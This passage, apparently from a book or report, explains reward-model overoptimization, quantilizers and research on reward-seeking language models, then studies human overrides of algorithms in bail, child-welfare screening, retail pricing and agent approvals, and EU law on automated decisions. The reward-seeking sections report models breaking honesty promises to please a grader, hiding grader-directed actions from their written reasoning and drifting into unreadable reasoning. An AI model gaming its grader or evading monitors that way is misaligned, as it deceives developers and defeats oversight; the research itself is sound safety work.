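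But light-tailed errors don't make a reward model safe, because the guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality. In the earlier example, the extra paragraphs that increase the error also make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice and conclude that the drift penalty can't be the only reason training with human feedback has worked as well as it has.

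### Choosing from the top instead of taking the best

Another approach is to stop looking for the maximum. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed a decision rule she called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 10%.

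MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives a guarantee that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting at random from the ordinary distribution. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses from the top 10% of actions, which makes no action more than ten times as likely as before. Expected cost weights each action's cost by its probability, so it also rises at most tenfold. The argument requires non-negative costs but no assumption about how the estimates go wrong.

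Suppose one ordinary answer in 10,000 is dangerous and does 1,000 units of harm, and the reward model mistakenly ranks these answers highest. The expected harm from choosing an ordinary answer at random is 0.1 units. It rises to 1 unit for a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 10% of answers, and to 10 units for one that chooses from the top 1%. A system that always takes the highest-scoring answer does 1,000 units of harm every time.

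Best-of-16 sampling can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, because the answer has to appear among the 16 candidates to be chosen. A drift penalty sets no such limit on individual answers. In the heavy-tailed example, the most overrated answers became a million times more likely, while the KL divergence hardly changed.

A quantilizer usually passes over the best action even when the estimates are right. Its guarantee limits expected harm only relative to ordinary actions, so a limit of ten times their expected harm offers little protection if those actions are often dangerous. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games. Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly, since ten successive choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as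 it would ordinarily be.

### When a model works out what the grader rewards

A language model can exploit a reward model's errors without any information about how the scoring works, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A more capable model may also learn that it is being graded and choose answers to suit the grader. The first model is like a loan applicant whose score happens to be too high, and the second is like an applicant who has found out which answers the lender rewards.

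*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of behaviour reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is something the model treats as true when it acts.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict between the two. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership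 valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership valued finishing the task. Any difference in the copies' behaviour must then come from what they learned about the grader and the leadership. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

Researchers tested versions of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The late version broke it 87% of the time when documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double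 quotation marks, showed a similar trend. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while its choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less.

As a check, the researchers also trained models to please a particular authority, and the method correctly identified which one. Still, the o3 results come from unreleased versions and a limited set of tasks. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, possibly because the documents contained so much about honesty.

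For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The effect didn't appear. Reward-seeking is therefore not an inevitable result of this kind of training, though one project on one other model can't show how common it is.

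Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

Training a model on a wide variety of tasks may encourage reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that. If a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them earns reward about a thousandth of the time, while reward-seeking can earn it on all of them. In a toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Adding variety is also a standard remedy for narrow tricks, so developers who use it may make reward-seeking more likely.

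### Where people come back in

Developers can't use the reward model's score to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse. They need people to compare answers from successive versions of the language model, and they have to keep these judgements out of the reward model's training. Even with a few hundred comparisons, they could easily miss a small decline. The optimizer's curse also applies if they test many versions and keep the one people liked most, so they should confirm that version's result with a second set of judgements.

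During training, developers can also ask people to compare answers from the current language model, then train a new reward model on the results. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. With four rounds, that is about 1.4 × βd. Taken literally, the formula also implies, implausibly, that four rounds would quadruple the highest achievable score. The researchers expect the formula to break down when there are too many rounds. New comparisons also don't remove the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

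Repeated rounds of training are now common, but they don't necessarily involve people. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a process in which a reward model or another language model scores new answers in each round. These answers expose the grader to unfamiliar cases, but only an outside check can reveal that it is scoring them badly.

Human judgement is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Their experiment couldn't capture this problem because they defined the gold model's scores as the truth. When people compare real answers, they may prefer those from a version of the model that has become better at seeming right. Labellers who can run the code or look up a source are harder to mislead than those who only read the answer.

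Reward-seeking weakens these checks further. A model that correctly predicts what evaluators want may do well in their comparisons and still behave differently where it expects no evaluation. Reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer is a possible but incomplete check. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned it in only 30–32%, so in some transcripts they took such actions without mentioning the grader.

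The reasoning may also become harder to read. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies how models trained on automatically checked rewards come to reason in strange, seemingly meaningless language. He proves that this training puts no limit on how far the language can drift, and that developers can't impose one without limiting the expected reward. Developers who want readable reasoning may therefore have to accept a lower reward.

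## Staff who may override the model: child-welfare calls, shop prices and bail

Many organisations let staff override a model to catch its mistakes. But staff can also replace correct outputs with wrong ones, and a more accurate model has more correct outputs to replace. The doctors who chose patients for the hospital care programme did about as well as picking at random among patients with similar scores. Studies of call screeners, judges and shop managers have had more varied results, which help explain when an override is worth allowing.

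### The case for leaving people out

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what a person will do: clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up the evidence, and statistical prediction, in which a formula does. He reviewed about 20 studies, on outcomes such as success in training and reoffending on parole, and the formulas almost always did at least as well as the experts. Later reviews of many more studies reached similar conclusions.

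Meehl accepted that people should sometimes ignore a formula, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and they know he has just broken his leg. But he warned that experts tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

Bail is a modern test of the same question. An American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, largely by predicting whether that person will miss a court date or commit a crime. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges with an algorithm. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The mortgage models had a similar gap in their data, because nobody knew how rejected applicants would have repaid.

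The researchers got around this by using differences between judges, which let them compare only defendants whose outcomes were known. The courts assign cases more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose each judge sees 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court or offend. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. The algorithm then takes the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten it rates riskiest. If six of those ten are among the 18, the 80 who remain free include only 12 who miss court or offend, compared with the strict judge's 15.

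Kleinberg and his co-authors also simulated replacing all the judges' decisions with the algorithm's. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the simulation has to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on similar people who went free.

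### How often an override has to be right

An algorithm that beats judges working alone might still do better with a judge checking it, depending on how well the judge can tell the algorithm's mistakes from its correct outputs.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90% of them right. A reviewer reverses 60% of the mistakes, but also 10% of the correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 60 decisions and spoils 90, so errors rise from 100 to 130.

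In general, let a be the share of decisions the model gets right, h the share of its mistakes that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. If all errors are equally costly, the reviewer reduces them only if

h / f > a / (1 − a).

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer reduces total errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct decision. If the model is right 75% of the time, the threshold falls to three times, and the reviewer in the example would reduce errors from 250 to 175. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore reduce errors when the model is new but add to them as the model improves.

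People tend to err in two opposite directions. Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, makes h too low. Algorithm aversion, or distrusting a model after seeing it make mistakes, can make f too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research on both. Time pressure and complex tasks may make automation bias worse, while having to answer for a decision reduces it. People become averse to an algorithm that repeats the same mistake, but they accept an algorithm more readily if they have some control over its output.

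Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as spotting a fault from an aircraft's cockpit, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Someone could in principle check the answer to a diagnostic task, whereas even the best forecasting model will regularly be wrong.

### Child-welfare calls with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and her co-authors then studied a case in which the model was wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call screeners decide which reports a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that uses administrative records to estimate each child's risk of being reported again and risk of being removed from home. The screener sees a single score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the system labels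 the report a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had worked from incorrect histories and displayed some incorrect scores. Most of these were close to the correct score, but some were far off. Creating such errors for an experiment would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores from the right data and compared them with what screeners had decided. Their sample covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, some from before the county introduced the model, and excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

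Screeners used the model. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the model was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They did not follow it blindly, though. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. When the score on screen was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

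The screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. The 57% is also hard to interpret, because many of the mislabelled reports may have had correct scores just under the cut-off, and screeners might have investigated a lot of them even without the label.

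The correct score is also only a prediction, so a screener who agrees with it can still make the wrong decision. But the social workers' findings support the screeners' decisions. Of the reports investigated after a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those the model had underestimated and 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners' other sources of information were a major reason for this. Screeners had heard the call, and they could look up the family's administrative records, which were correct even when many values in the model's copy were wrongly set to zero. They had also learned to do the job without a score. It is unknown whether people hired after the model was introduced would do as well.

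### Why most judges make things worse

Bail judges also have information that the algorithm doesn't use, but most seem to use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often override it.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more missed court dates and new arrests, even if that judge predicts as well as others. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They had to estimate what would happen if the court released everyone below a given risk score, including people whom judges had jailed.

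To estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant below a certain score were released, the researchers extended the trend across judges. Suppose that, among these defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Extending the line suggests a rate of about 14% if a judge released everyone. The researchers repeated this for cut-offs that matched the full range of judges' release rates. They got similar results with other ways of extending the trend.

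On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the court data, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, while the less successful ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

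The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants with low risk scores. At a given release rate, misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change.

A judge's record is a noisy estimate of skill, so a court that let only the 10% of judges with the best records override the model would include some who had been lucky. Angelova and colleagues allowed for this noise when they estimated the share of good judges. A court that wanted to identify individual good judges would have to shrink each judge's record towards the average, or test the chosen judges on new cases.

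A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may worry less about being blamed for a release that the algorithm recommended.

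Overrides can also be unfair even when they are rare. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite an earlier study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low- and moderate-risk recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides, together with differences between counties, widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga's team found no sign that screeners' use of the model added to racial disparities.

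### Car parts: changing the order or changing the forecast

Companies can test overrides more directly by randomly blocking some of them. An American car-parts retailer used a tool that recommended which products to remove from which shops, and its merchants could override it to keep a product. In a field experiment with about 4,400 products, the company followed the tool's recommendations in a randomly chosen 15% of the shops concerned and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They helped with products whose sales were still growing but hurt with mature and declining ones. This may be because merchants know things about new products that don't yet appear in the sales history.

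Two of the researchers and a third colleague later tried a different arrangement in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025). They let merchants at a spare parts chain change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

The bakery example from the start shows why it may matter whether a person corrects the forecast or the order. Suppose the baker hears about a street festival that will raise average demand from 100 loaves to 140. If the baker enters 140 as the forecast, the decision rule adds its usual margin and the order comes to about 153. A baker who changes the order directly may well write 140 and lose the margin, even though the information about the festival was right. Correcting the forecast uses what the person knows and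 still lets the rule account for the costs of error.

The two experiments also involved different decisions, which may help explain their opposite results. Kesavan and his co-authors found that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily bring more profit, so a company that scores its merchants only on forecast accuracy could encourage the wrong adjustments.

### Zara: managers who cut prices too soon

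Overrides can also come from habit. To maximise revenue from its end-of-season sales, the Spanish fashion retailer Zara introduced a tool that recommends price cuts. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool increased sales revenue by 5.8%. Zara left the final decision to the manager responsible for each country and expected these managers to follow the tool because their pay rose with revenue.

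Zara's managers often did not follow the tool's price recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined the sales at the end of the autumn and winter season of 2010. Managers for countries where Zara owned the shops accepted the recommended price 61.0% of the time, and managers for franchise countries 46.4%. They often cut a price in a week when the tool recommended no change. The median recommendation was no cut, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

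Before the tool arrived, managers cut the price of anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, but selling out doesn't always bring in the most money. If a shop can sell 70 of its 100 remaining coats at €50 or all of them at €30, the higher price brings in €3,500 and the lower one €3,000. The extra €500 is harder to notice than the unsold coats because it appears only in a calculation. Managers were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendations when stock was selling slowly. Each extra week that a product would take to sell out raised the chance by about one percentage point.

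Each additional group of products to price made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, but made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to do so. A heavier workload can therefore make people rely more on either their old rule or the tool.

In 2011 Zara then added the revenue measure that the tool was maximising to managers' screens, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added the manager's own result from the same week of the previous year. After the second change, franchise managers' acceptance rate for recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own shops. It rose most among those who had accepted the fewest recommendations. All managers got the new screens at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

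The study measures agreement with the tool and doesn't test individual overrides. Given the pilot's results, most of the overrides probably lost money, but some managers may have known about a local event or a change in fashion.

### Zalando: blocking the worst overrides

The online fashion retailer Zalando did test this. Its algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers, who each follow one kind of clothing closely, can override it to give a bigger discount. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of these discounts.

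In the first, they ranked the overrides by comparing the company's forecast profit margins at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. They then blocked a random selection of overrides from the worse half, in an experiment covering about 33,000 products. Over 15 days, blocking raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because these products must have been making little or no profit at the managers' prices.

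The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides whatever their predicted quality. Among products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly on average. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though this time the increase wasn't statistically significant.

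One weakness of the managers' discounts was that they were the same in every country, while the algorithm could vary its discounts by country. But limits on sudden price changes restricted the algorithm, and a manager with good reason could exceed them.

Huelden and colleagues suggest filtering overrides by predicted margin. This would probably help, but because the filter relies on the company's forecasts, it could block an override by a manager who has noticed that a forecast is wrong. Both experiments also lasted only about two weeks, too short to show what happened to clothes that didn't sell at the higher prices.

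### Rents: when the alleged harm is agreement itself

In these shops, overrides were judged by their effect on the company. A dispute about American rents shows that this isn't always the right test. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords and so helped them keep rents up together. The department also described an "auto-accept" feature that could put recommended rents into effect without a person approving each one.

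The alleged harm was coordination between landlords, which more careful human review wouldn't necessarily have prevented. A property manager who checked every recommendation and approved only the profitable ones could have kept rents just as high.

The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 therefore mainly restricts the data and software. RealPage may not use competitors' private data to calculate current rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

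### What happens across hundreds of experiments

The results from bail and shops fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

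One study that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. A person made the final decision in nearly all the reviewed experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

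The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations because the better of two noisy results is probably a little too high, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. But if people and AI are equally good and each result comes from 50 participants, the bias adds only about 0.08, so it can't explain most of the shortfall.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

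Results were better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, and those studies may differ in other ways too. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 review had found no such effect.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, often rely on the user to approve risky steps. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. It also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%.

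A high approval rate doesn't show that people approve carelessly, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful and users refuse 70. They may have refused all 50 harmful actions, or none. To estimate how often users catch harmful actions, a developer could insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many of these users refuse. People may also review requests more carefully if they receive fewer, since someone who has just approved 30 routine steps may not read the next one closely.

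### Giving people the cases where they can help

A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has little basis for disagreeing with its estimate. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the original records, but when a Robodebt officer had only the annual income figure, a manual check added nothing. Before adding a reviewer, an organisation should work out what information that person will have that the model lacks. If that information is easy to record, adding it to the model's inputs may be better. A flat percentage on every price, like Zillow's alleged overlays, contains no information about individual cases.

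It also helps to send reviewers only the cases the model is uncertain about. Suppose the model with 90% accuracy is uncertain about 200 of its 1,000 decisions and gets 80 of those wrong, leaving only 20 mistakes in the other 800. The reviewer still reverses 60% of mistakes and 10% of correct decisions.

| What the reviewer checks | Mistakes corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
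| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1,000 decisions | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| The 200 uncertain decisions | 48 | 12 | 64 |

The same person makes decisions worse by checking every case but improves them by checking only a fifth. In practice the difference may be smaller, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. A method called learning to defer accounts for this by training the model to hand a case to a person when the person is more likely to get it right, and to keep an uncertain case if the person would probably do even worse.

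Neither approach deals with errors that a model makes with high confidence. In Allegheny County, false zeros could make a dangerous report look safe, and a system that sent people only uncertain cases might never have shown that report to a screener. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

Staff can spend more time on each case when they have fewer to review. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that raised alerts for 18% of hospital patients yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff who receive so many alerts may start to ignore them. At Zalando, pricing managers approve the category managers' discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits each country but do not check individual prices.

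Another option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the model's output. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 74% of cases, and 97% of those shared answers will be right. In the other 26%, the model will be right about 69% of the time, so those cases deserve a second look. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the reviewer sees the model's answer first and tends to go along with it. Recording a judgement first makes every case take longer, so it suits decisions where an error would be serious. The studies of bail and child welfare didn't test it.

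### Finding out whether overrides work

An organisation can learn what its model is missing by asking staff to give a reason for each override. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention several companies that improved their algorithms after finding out why people did not follow them. The reasons can also reveal faults in the system. If several screeners in one month had written that a family's history was missing from the score, the county might have noticed the false zeros sooner.

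But if staff must give a reason only when they override the model, accepting its output becomes the easy choice. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would reduce that effect. Targets for agreeing with the model, like those naviHealth reportedly set, discourage overrides even more.

The number of overrides doesn't show whether staff are doing a good job. In a large pilot described by Liu and her co-authors, caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers. Whether they were right to ignore it depends on how good its recommendations were. To find out, an organisation needs to know what happened after the overrides and what would have happened without them.

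The simplest way to test overrides is to block a random share of them and compare the results, as Zalando and the car parts retailer did. If bad outcomes follow 25% of blocked overrides and 20% of those that take effect, the organisation needs about 1,100 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large shop can collect that many in a week, but a small court may need years, and few employees will ever make enough overrides to test their individual judgement reliably.

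Nobody should randomly block a screener who wants to send help to a child. In situations like this, an organisation can instead compare staff who receive similar cases by chance, as the bail researchers did, or have independent experts review a random sample of decisions without seeing the model's score.

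## European law on scores that decide: the SCHUFA ruling and human oversight

European Union law may require an organisation that acts on a model's estimate to involve a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that computers make alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. Both laws are harder to apply when a person formally decides but nearly always follows the score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on such a case.

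### Article 22 and the gap it left

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

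According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommends. The regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The rule is harder to apply when two organisations are involved. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score and a bank refuses a loan because of it. The agency can say that it only supplied information. The bank can say that one of its employees made the decision, but it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. An applicant who wants to know what went wrong may therefore get no answer from either.

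### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. It estimates how likely someone is to repay from the past behavior of people with similar characteristics.

The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which details it had used or how much each one counted. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions.

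Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

On December 7, 2023, the CJEU ruled that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court worked through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
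2. **The decision must be based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low.

For the second condition, the Court considered how SCHUFA produced the score, which it did without human involvement. The score therefore still falls under Article 22 if the bank relies on it heavily, even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

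The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection between the agency and the bank. If calculating the score were only a preparatory step, Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency, and the applicant couldn't get a proper explanation from the bank because the bank generally doesn't have the necessary information. Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the agency itself now has to comply with Article 22 when lenders rely heavily on its scores.

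The ruling still allows credit scores, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions to Article 22, because the Court described the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The contract exception fits poorly, since the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA.

The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of Germany's data protection act could authorise the scoring. That section allows businesses to use a score if, among other things, the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and don't consist only of addresses. The court doubted that this was enough, because section 31 regulates the use of a score but not its calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was compatible with EU law, but said that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if it were not.

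### When a lender doesn't draw strongly on a score

The judgment gives no percentage, but a bank that refuses almost everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score. A bank presumably doesn't if it also considers income, debts and its own experience with the customer, and these often change the result.

The refusal rate alone can be misleading. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores. It may have followed the score, or it may have checked their payslips and found that nearly all of them couldn't afford the loan.

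A better test is to compare applicants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who should be similar in other ways. If the approval rate jumps from 5% to 85% at the cut-off, the score is determining the outcome. If it rises only from 55% to 60%, other information probably matters more.

A lower refusal rate doesn't show that the bank's staff are using good judgement either. An employee could approve 40 of the 200 low scorers at random, which would make the bank look less dependent on the score without improving its decisions. If regulators treated frequent overrides as proof of human judgement, the override rate would become a target for banks. A better test would be whether the 40 borrowers repaid more often than people with such scores usually do.

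The ruling also makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could count as an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank with a strict cut-off, but only as information when it goes to a landlord who also talks to the applicant's previous landlords.

After the ruling, SCHUFA said most of its customers had told it that the scores were important but not usually decisive on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the Wiesbaden court's finding, although that finding concerned bank loans and SCHUFA has other kinds of customers. Customers also had a reason to give this answer, since it would keep the scores outside Article 22. SCHUFA later announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that people could calculate themselves.

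In February 2024, the German government proposed a bill that would have covered how scores are calculated as well as how they are used. It would have prohibited agencies from basing scores on data such as home addresses or social media activity. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed that November.

### What explanation the applicant can demand

OQ's case established that an agency can be responsible for an automated decision, but left open how much the agency has to explain. The CJEU answered that question in C-203/22, a case from Vienna. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

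In February 2025, the Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* adds that it must describe the procedure actually applied, so the person can tell which of their data the company used and how.

A company must do more than hand over a complicated formula. The Court suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an applicant who learns that two more years at the same address would have changed the result can check whether the agency has the right moving date.

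A company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

Explanations can also make a score easier to game, as the Kenyan phone experiment showed. An agency can limit this by relying on information that is hard to fake, such as a record of past repayments.

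### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act takes a different approach from the GDPR. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as far as is appropriate:

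- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't have to make them check every decision. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

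Article 14 covers only AI, and the Act's definition isn't meant to include systems that simply apply rules written by people. A fixed formula like Robodebt's would therefore probably fall outside Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

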